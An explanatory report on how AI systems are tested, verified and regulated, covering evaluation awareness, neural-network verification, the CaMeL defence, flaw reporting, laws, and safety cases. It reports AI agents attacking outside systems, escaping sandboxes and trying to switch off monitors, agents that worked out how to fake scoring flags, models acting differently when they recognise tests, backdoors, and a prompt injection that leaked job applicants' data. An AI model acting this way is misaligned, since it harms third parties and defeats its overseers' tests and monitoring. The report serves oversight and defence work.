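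The same researchers found a way to prove that a rare failure exists without waiting for it to occur by chance. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a harmful answer begins with three tokens whose probabilities are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.5, the model will begin that way once in 10,000 attempts on average. Their program searches for such openings and adds up their probabilities. The total is a guaranteed minimum for the rate of harmful answers to that prompt, provided that the oracle judged them correctly. A low total doesn't show that the model is safe, because the search may have missed some openings.

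A developer can learn little about attackers from even a perfect random test, because attackers don't choose inputs at random. If one input in 1,000 makes a model fail, ordinary users will run into the failure occasionally, but an attacker has to find only one such input and can then reuse it. The input may be so strange that no ordinary user would write it, so the failure rate in ordinary use could be zero while an attacker succeeds every time. Testing with real attacks helps, but the measured success rate applies only to attackers like those who took part.

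### Repair by retraining

An engineer can repair the SQL program by changing a few lines, and can see which other parts of the program use them. To repair the coding agent, the developer might retrain the model on examples of hostile documentation. But the model uses the same weights to write code and to read honest documentation, so training it to resist the attack may also make it ignore legitimate installation instructions.

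Such side effects are common enough that developers should look for them. Robust image classifiers, for example, are less accurate on ordinary images, and adversarial training made the "Sleeper Agents" backdoors harder to detect. Changes to ordinary code can break distant features too, but engineers can usually trace the connection afterwards. They can be far less confident about which training example made a model too suspicious.

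Retraining also makes old test results less useful. A team that ran 3,000 clean tests on the previous weights has to repeat them, because the bound on the failure rate doesn't carry over to the new weights. Once the team has trained the model on an attack that used to work, resisting that attack shows only that the model learned the example. Nazeri and colleagues suggest fine-tuning models on the harmful answers that their search finds. This is sensible, but the developer then needs different prompts to test whether the fine-tuning worked.

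### Models that recognise tests

Ordinary software can be programmed to behave differently in a test, but a model may do so without anyone intending it. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell that it is being tested.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) summarises early findings that Claude 3 Opus remarked on being tested during an information-finding exercise, and that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could often identify the purpose of a test of its alignment (how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions). *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at detecting tests. The models included versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The improvement followed a power law, a regular curve that lets researchers predict the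 ability from a model's size.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes could distinguish test prompts from prompts typical of real use in all six models examined. The best probe for each model had a ROC-AUC above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Test questions tend to have their own style, though, and a probe might detect that style even if the model makes no use of it.

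Recognising a test matters only if the model then acts differently, and there is less evidence about that. In a simulation from Anthropic's work on the incidents of 2026, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time, and only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. A test can therefore make a model look worse than it would be in real use. It can also make a model look better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked out how to fake their flags, but didn't submit the fakes because they expected the scorer to check. A tester who looked only at the submitted answers would have thought the agents were honest.

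Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real uses but never when it recognises that it is being tested, and it recognises nine tests in ten. In 3,000 tests, it will fail to recognise about 300 and misbehave in about three of those. The measured rate will be about 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. If the model recognises every test, it will pass all 3,000, and the 3/n formula will give an upper bound of 0.1% even though the true rate is 1%.

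Pre-release results therefore need support from other evidence. Testers can build tasks from records of real use and check whether models behave differently when they mention being tested. They can also use a probe to look for signs that a model recognises a test without saying so. Monitoring after release avoids the problem, but by then any harm is real. Making tests more realistic is probably the best first step, although it will become harder if larger models keep getting better at recognising tests.

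### Ordinary tests can't prove the absence of bugs either

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed decades ago that testing can reveal bugs but can't prove there are none. OpenAI's package service was ordinary software, and its flaws still surprised the people who relied on it. Attackers choose inputs for ordinary programs too, so 3,000 random requests measure a server's resistance to attack no better than 3,000 random prompts measure a model's.

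With ordinary code, however, engineers can combine tests with what they learn from reading the code. Suppose the proxy around the coding agent compares each destination with a list and refuses any that isn't on it. An engineer can see from the code that every unlisted destination leads to the same refusal, so a few tests of that refusal support a conclusion about millions of destinations, as long as the proxy reads the addresses correctly. Nobody can look at a model's weights and tell which untested documentation it will handle in the same way as the documentation already tested. If the model refuses 10,000 hostile instructions, that is good evidence of some resistance, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse the next one.

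The difference between testing learned components and testing ordinary code is smaller for some systems than for others. Nobody understands every interaction in an operating-system kernel with millions of lines of code, so a test that finds no flaws still leaves a lot of doubt. And researchers can now prove properties of some small neural networks.

### Proving properties of a neural network

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a system has a property for every permitted input, instead of trying inputs one at a time. The certified classifiers discussed earlier for adversarial images depend on such methods. One common method calculates the range of values each neuron can produce. If a neuron computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must be between 0.5 and 1.1. The program repeats this for each layer, and if the correct label's score stays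 above all the others, no permitted change to the image can alter the label.

The ranges can become too wide to be useful. Suppose two neurons both output x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next neuron subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but a program that treats the two outputs as unrelated will calculate a range from −1 to 1. Splitting the range of x in half and checking each half separately narrows the result to between −0.5 and 0.5, and further splits narrow it more. This works well with one input, but splitting the range of each of the 3,072 numbers in a small photograph once would produce 2³⁰⁷² cases, so verifiers need good methods for choosing which splits to make.

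Neural network verifiers have become good at proving that a network has a given property or finding an input that breaks it. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results of 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or about 94%, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding an input that broke it in 1,182. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters. The makers of the second-place tool built it with Claude Code in two months, so AI may also speed up the development of verifiers.

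Larger networks are still harder to verify, even when developers train them to be easy to verify. Given up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 problems, the verifier α,β-CROWN failed to settle 6.58% for one CIFAR-10 classifier and 14.33% for a wider version of the same network.

Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are even harder to verify. Their attention step gives each token a weight based on its relevance. The weights must add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others, and a verifier that treats them separately gets ranges that are too wide. The competition's benchmark for image transformers used two networks with at most 76,000 parameters, while Llama 3.1 8B has more than 100,000 times as many. Both benchmark networks labelled only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

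In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) solved one part of the attention problem exactly. They tested their method on small models that read images of handwritten digits as 16 patches. Under one limit on changes to the pixels, it certified 77.8% of correctly labelled images when the model only had to tell 0 from 1, compared with 20.3% for an older method. When the model had to recognise all ten digits, the figures were 1.2% and 0.1%. This is good progress, but on a very small problem. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), which looks for simpler mathematical machines that could stand in for transformers, still calls verifying language models an urgent need.

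A faster verifier wouldn't remove the need for a specification. Many problems in the competition involve checking whether small changes to one image can alter its label, and the result doesn't apply to other images. The most useful proofs cover small networks whose tasks are easy to define. One set of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs, advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, and engineers can state what the advice must be for whole ranges of positions. Some networks in the competition estimate how many results a database search will return, and verifiers can check that the estimate never falls when the search becomes broader. This is a metamorphic relation like those that testers use, but a proof covers every pair of searches in the range instead of a sample.

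Language is much harder to describe in this way. The competition includes a text benchmark in which a language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers and a small network classifies them. The verifier checks the small network over a box of numbers that contains several rewordings of a sentence. The proof doesn't cover the language model, and another rewording might fall outside the box.

Verifiers can have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect, including cases where a tool reported a counterexample but didn't supply a valid one. The winner had one such result. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a component may behave differently in practice on an input very close to a limit.

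### Enforcing rules outside the model

A developer who moves the rule into ordinary code does not have to prove anything about the model. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, does this for prompt injection. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, CaMeL divides the work between two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out the plan.

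Suppose a user asks an AI system to summarise some meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague. The first model receives only this request and writes a short program to find the notes, summarise them and send the summary. The second model reads the notes and writes the summary, but it has no tools. The interpreter runs the program, calls the tools, and labels each piece of data with its source and permitted readers. A hostile instruction in the notes can't add a step to the program, though it can still spoil the summary.

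Sometimes the program has to take a detail from the untrusted material, such as the colleague's address. An attacker might then change the address without changing the plan, so before sending anything, the interpreter checks whether the recipient may read the data. This check is ordinary code and engineers can test it as such, but it works only if someone has written the right policy.

CaMeL's security makes an agent somewhat less useful, though reports differ on how much. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, while keeping task performance comparable. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL's code for this comparison, and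 they don't report how many tasks an undefended agent completed, so CaMeL may not be responsible for all of the failures.

A design that keeps untrusted text away from the planner probably hinders some tasks more than others. A fixed plan suits the meeting notes, but the coding agent often has to read the faulty code before choosing its next step, and the design makes that difficult.

Combining several protected agents can also break the protection. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. Each used CaMeL without additional data policies. A hostile entry in the database reached the coordinator as data, and the coordinator included it in a written request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent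 the applicants' details to an outsider.

Like the SQL program, the coordinator had joined untrusted text to a command. The fix was also similar, and the new version sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. Across a benchmark of such systems, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The fix made the agents less useful, but only modestly so for the most capable models.

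Peters-Gill and colleagues also tried a different attack, which relied on taking over a single agent, and ordinary CaMeL stopped it in all five trials. Five clean trials alone would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%. The result is more convincing than that because CaMeL's design explains it. The agent's planner never received the hostile text, so the trials only had to show that the software followed the design.

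### Reporting a flaw in a model

Systems for reporting software vulnerabilities are built for flaws that belong to a particular product, that others can reproduce, and that a later version will fix. The flaws OpenAI reported in Artifactory were of this kind.

A flaw in a model may be hard to reproduce. If a prompt produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, someone who tries it 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong and may reject the report. A useful report therefore includes the number of attempts and how many succeeded, along with the settings, the tools and any other text in the prompt. The developer may also have changed the model since the flaw was found, and outsiders usually can't go back to an older version of a hosted model to check.

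Existing forms for reporting flaws and incidents in AI often don't ask for enough detail. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. Developers said they need to know the exact version of a model and how the reporter accessed it. Claude, for example, is available through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products, and its behaviour may differ between them. Most forms asked only for the model's name or left the other details to a free-text box. The forms had from seven to 53 fields, since a long form helps the recipient but discourages reporting.

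Reporters may also struggle to find the right form. Some systems accept only security vulnerabilities and others only incidents that have already caused harm, so a report about a model that gives dangerous advice may not clearly fit either. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, and only one gives guidance on child sexual abuse material, which reporters could break the law by sending as evidence.

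Because the same attack often works on several companies' models, one discovery may require several reports. Companies don't share the reports they receive with each other by default, and publishing the attack would also alert people who want to use it. Longpre and colleagues built an open-source form that can send one standardised report to several developers and public databases, which should save reporters a lot of repeated work. Each developer still has to decide when it has fixed the flaw. If a prompt used to work once in 1,000 attempts, the developer would need to see it fail about 3,000 times in a row to be reasonably sure that the rate had fallen at all, and a reworded prompt might still work.

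## What do rules require, and what do developers report doing?

Developers mostly decide for themselves how much testing is enough. Laws, standards and official guidance call on them to protect their development environments and test for security, but the main texts don't set a result that a model or sandbox has to achieve. The texts also differ in force. A company that breaks a law can be fined. Standards are technical specifications that companies follow by choice unless a law or contract requires them, and guidance is only advice.

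### Government guidance

The NCSC and its American counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with agencies from other countries in November 2023. The guidelines advise developers to separate environments that hold sensitive code or data, and to release a model only after a security evaluation such as red teaming. They also recommend investigating the suppliers of outside models and scanning third-party code, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* (2023). The guidelines concentrate on attackers who want to steal or damage a model. They are much less useful to a team whose own agent is trying to escape its sandbox, though the NCSC's August 2026 advice on outgoing connections partly fills this gap.

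NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) extends the agency's general advice on writing secure software to AI. It recommends checking training data for signs of poisoning before use, recording where the data came from, and including adversarial examples in tests. It also covers the separation of development environments. Companies can choose which recommendations to follow.

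In December 2025, NIST issued a preliminary draft of a security profile that covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The public comment period has closed, and NIST is reviewing the responses. The project's page is now called *Cyber SI Profile* because the White House has ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

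The same order renamed a second project, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls, and an overlay adapts it to one kind of system. NIST has proposed one overlay for AI developers and two for agents. Its January 2026 outline covers only predictive AI, so teams that train agents must still rely mostly on the 2024 advice.

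### The European standard

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards organisation ETSI, is more demanding. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. A company that claims to meet the standard must do everything marked "shall", while "should" marks a recommendation.

Developers must create dedicated environments for development and model tuning, with technical controls that keep them separate and limit privileges. Training data that isn't public must stay inside the training and development environments. The team behind the coding agent could meet much of this with a separate cluster and restricted accounts. It could arguably leave the cluster's internet connection open, because the clause doesn't mention outgoing traffic, although the principle of limiting privileges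 supports restricting it.

ETSI requires developers to record how they obtained and used public data, but it doesn't require them to test for poisoned data. It requires the record because it accepts that developers will probably discover poisoning after training, if at all. The record should include the web address of each page and the time of collection. This is a sensible response to the weakness of current detectors, but the record helps only once someone has reported a poisoned source.

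ETSI requires developers to have every model tested as part of a security assessment before they release it. It says they should use independent testers with relevant skills and repeat the assessment after a major update. It doesn't specify the number of attacks, the attackers' skill or the highest acceptable success rate. A developer who tried a few old prompts and one who paid experts for three months of adaptive attacks could therefore both say they had tested their model. An assessor who follows ETSI's separate specification for assessing compliance might reject the first developer's claim.

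The testing requirement also applies only to released models. An internal research model does not need this assessment, even though it could break into another company's systems during an evaluation. Its developer would still have to follow the rules on development environments. The standard is not intended for academics who build systems purely for research.

Another clause requires developers to design AI systems that withstand adversarial attacks. Nobody can currently guarantee this for a language model, and ETSI warns that a higher level of risk will remain after developers apply the controls. Developers would do better to read the clause as a duty to limit the damage from attacks that succeed.

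### Laws in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants, separately from general-purpose models. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent and detect data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial inputs, among other attacks. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

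The model behind the coding agent is more likely to fall under Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate the model, document adversarial testing, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

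The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market. But for models with systemic risk, its introductory text calls for measures throughout the model's life. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to protecting these models throughout their lives, and they set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop.

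The code also treats the model as a possible insider threat. Its measures include checks for tampering with training data and sandboxes, such as virtual machines, meant to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out. These measures are much more relevant to the failures of 2026 than the general wording of Article 55. But a sandbox built to keep a model's weights inside may still let an agent attack someone else. Each signatory also chooses its own security goal.

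In August 2026 the Commission sent requests for information on security practices. Under the Act, a provider that gives incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This makes such answers more credible than a company blog post, but a developer can still be honestly mistaken. If asked in June, Anthropic would have wrongly said that its cyber evaluations were offline.

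California requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased weights and some risks from internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* responds to the Californian and European rules. Its risk processes apply to OpenAI's released models, and to some internal models if they might evade human oversight. In September 2026 California passed two laws that create a framework for independent evaluation and audits, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

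| Text and status | Poisoning | Adversarial tests | Separate environments | Outside audit | Measurable pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC and CISA guidelines, guidance | Named as a threat | Red teaming recommended | Recommended | Not required | None |
| NIST's 2024 practices, guidance | Data checks recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Not required | None |
| ETSI's requirements, standard | Data records required, but no test | Security testing required, method left open | Required | Independent testers recommended | None |
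| AI Act, Article 15, law | Measures required where appropriate | Measures required where appropriate | Not named | Not in this article | None |
| AI Act, Article 55, law | Not named | Required | Not named | Not required | None |
| EU code of practice, voluntary | Checks for tampering | Included in model evaluations | Sandboxes around models | Expected, with exceptions | None; signatories set their own goals |

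The last column is empty for good reasons. A legislator who set a maximum attack success rate in 2024 would have chosen it for weaker models and weaker attackers, and developers could have trained their models to pass that test. But a rule can set a measurable requirement for ordinary code without these problems. For example, it could require that no request from the sandbox reach a server outside the allow-list. That requirement will make as much sense in five years as it does now, and an inspector could check it in an afternoon.

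### RAND's five security levels

The security levels that Nevo and colleagues proposed in a 2024 RAND report are the closest thing to a common scale. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker that a developer's security would probably stop from stealing a model's weights.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
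| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies | $10 million |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations | $1 billion |

The attacker's skill, time and existing access matter as well as the budget. RAND recommends protections for each level, such as limiting who can handle the weights and controlling every route by which they could leave. A company can use the levels to decide what to build next. It can't easily prove by testing that it has reached level 5, because few people outside a government could stage an attack at that level.

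A high RAND level doesn't mean that the developer's sandboxes are good. Coder's chief executive notes in TechRadar that RAND graded the danger of theft from a laboratory, not whether a sandbox can contain an agent. The agent already has permission to run inside the laboratory and can do harm without stealing the weights.

Limiting a cluster's outgoing traffic is a common way to protect weights from theft, but it does almost nothing to stop an agent from attacking another company. At a limit of one million bits per second, a thief would need about three months to copy a terabyte of weights, which gives staff time to notice. An agent could send a 100-kilobyte attack program to another company in less than a second.

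Some protections, such as keeping a cluster off the internet, make it harder both for someone to steal weights and for an agent to reach a third party's server. A developer should still assess the two risks separately, because an internal service like OpenAI's package server can undo the cluster's isolation.

### Surveys of practice

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed engineers who built machine-learning systems and security staff who would respond to attacks on them. They asked people at 28 organisations how they protected these systems. At 25 of the organisations, people said they didn't have the right tools. When asked which attack would affect them most, interviewees chose data poisoning most often.

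For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. They asked how people used AI at work and compared the answers with the six attacks researchers had studied most. All six were possible in practice, but researchers often assumed attackers had more information than they would in practice.

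These studies are useful as history, but they are a poor guide to the largest AI developers today. Most participants used AI in ordinary businesses, and the questions were about attacks on models and didn't require them to consider whether an agent might break out of its training environment. The samples were also too small, or too dependent on who agreed to take part, to show how common each practice was across the industry.

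### What the laboratories disclose

The largest developers now publish much more about their testing than Kumar and colleagues' interviewees could have described, but nearly all of it is self-reported. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (2026) notes that much of the testing at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic remains in-house. Google says it tests its Gemini models with automated evaluations and attacks by specialist teams. In a November 2026 paper, Anthropic criticised tests that use a single prompt or count only refusals, because a model may refuse at first and give in later in the conversation.

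Since the July incident, OpenAI has reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains frontier models offline and has its strongest models attack the sandboxes continuously. It says a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

OpenAI also reports far more monitoring than before the incident. Classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). As of August, OpenAI required this for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its earlier flagship. It also tested its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to switch the monitors off.

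These descriptions are specific enough that an outsider would know to ask next how many escape attempts were made, how long each one lasted and how many succeeded. "Continuous red-teaming" could mean ten attempts a month or ten thousand. METR and Redwood found further weaknesses in October, which is also a reason not to accept a developer's own assessment as final.

Developers have long said they wanted outside scrutiny. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the safety policies of three leading companies, all of which said only that they intended to explore ways to hold themselves accountable, such as oversight by a board or a third party. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo plans to have six people working inside OpenAI for four months.

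Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. This is narrower than a general audit. OpenAI will provide training checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), data, monitoring systems and access to researchers. A developer can't easily fake all of this, but the assessors still depend on OpenAI to show them the right records.

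In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's offer to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI instead provides access according to what each assessment needs. This may be enough to test Apollo's four claims, but an assessor with an employee's access could also find problems that nobody had anticipated.

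### Safety cases before training

Engineers in industries such as nuclear power have to write a safety case, not just a list of the tests they ran. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already considered using such arguments to justify developing an AI system as well as deploying it.

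OpenAI adopted this broader use in September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. By November it said it had introduced safety cases into its own process.

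For the coding agent, the main claim might be that the training run will not harm anyone outside the company. The team could support it with three smaller claims:

- The sandbox can reach only the package mirror, which the invariant test checks before every run.
- The mirror has no route to the internet, even for an agent that attacks it.
- If either claim turns out to be wrong, staff will stop the run before the agent can do serious damage.

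The third claim also needs evidence, such as a drill in which a decoy credential sets off an alarm at 3 a.m. and the team measures how long the run continues. Writing the argument down makes weak points harder to overlook. To make an argument like this before July, OpenAI would have had to show that its package service was secure too.

Backup layers improve the case only if they don't fail for the same reason. Suppose an agent escapes its sandbox in one run in 100, and a monitor misses one escape in 100. If the two failures are independent, an agent will escape unnoticed in one run in 10,000. But if the monitor misses half of the escapes because it accepts the same reasoning that led the agent to attack, the rate is about one in 200. Anthropic's trouble with monitors that accepted a model's mistaken beliefs shows that monitors can fail this way.

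OpenAI's guidelines cover much of the evidence that such a case would need. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the guidelines recommend reviewing training data both by hand and with agents, and adjusting graders to penalise cheating. The guidelines also say that developers should measure how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress. Developers should attack the sandbox and every service the model could access, and store transcripts where nobody can overwrite them. An urgent alert should pause the run automatically, without waiting for the person on call.

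A team has to write the case before it has the model that the run will produce. A sandbox that holds the model on the first day may not hold a more capable version three weeks later. OpenAI therefore recommends testing the sandbox with checkpoints from the training run, after checking that the test is safe. The team then has to update the case as the model changes. OpenAI says it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it knows less about the model's behaviour, which seems sensible.

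Mowshowitz gives more detail on approval in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026). The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist all have to agree. The guidelines also ask for written dissent and for investigations of serious incidents, with public disclosure afterwards. Mowshowitz would also let the board and ordinary technical staff block a run. He wants an attempted attack to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the agent gives up. This would be a useful change, since 50 blocked attacks would be important evidence about the model in the sandbox.

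He doubts that the full list would be a proper safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, and he worries about any approach based on listing risks, presumably because nobody can list them all. The guidelines also do not cover deployment, including a developer's use of its own models for everyday work.

### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

Stricter environments slow development and use more computing. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's new requirements took substantial engineering work and delayed its frontier research, and that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers (running a model, as opposed to updating its weights). If a training run spends 60% of its computing on monitored inference, the total rises by 12%. A large company can absorb this, but it may lose time to a rival that doesn't take the same precautions.

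The security researcher Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, replies that outsiders are entitled to expect that a training run won't interfere with their systems, and that the difficulty of guaranteeing this is the laboratory's problem. His argument is persuasive for agents that can attack real companies, because the victims never agreed to bear the risk, but less so for a student who trains a small model to sort photographs. Requirements should therefore depend on what the model can do. Binding rules would also reduce the advantage that careless developers have over careful ones. OpenAI itself asked Congress in September for mandatory rules on testing, independent assessment and cybersecurity.

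Developers also have a legitimate reason to keep some results secret. A report that describes an unpatched vulnerability in a sandbox could help an attacker, or an agent that finds the report in its training data. But a company could give the same reason for hiding an embarrassing result. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is meant to prevent this. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

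This arrangement is weakest in its handling of what employees tell the assessors. Apollo can't publish information from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to say so. Readers would then know that something is missing, but they might not know how worried to be.

The most serious objection to written rules is that people can satisfy them without becoming more careful. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before resigning, blames the industry's culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He argues that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. OpenAI replies that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

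A written rule can help a careful employee in an otherwise careless company. Someone on call who wants to stop an expensive run is in a much stronger position if the written procedure already requires it. Robinson is probably right that a company in a hurry can write an excellent safety case and then ignore the next alarm, but his preferred examples, nuclear plants and busy airports, also have many written rules and backup systems that catch human errors.

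A requirement to "conduct appropriate testing" encourages box-ticking because developers can meet it by filling in a form. They would find it much harder to meet a more specific requirement with paperwork alone, such as letting an outside team attack the sandbox for a month and publish the number of escapes. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which could write such requirements. Because these companies would also have to meet the requirements, governments and independent testers would need a say in setting the pass mark.
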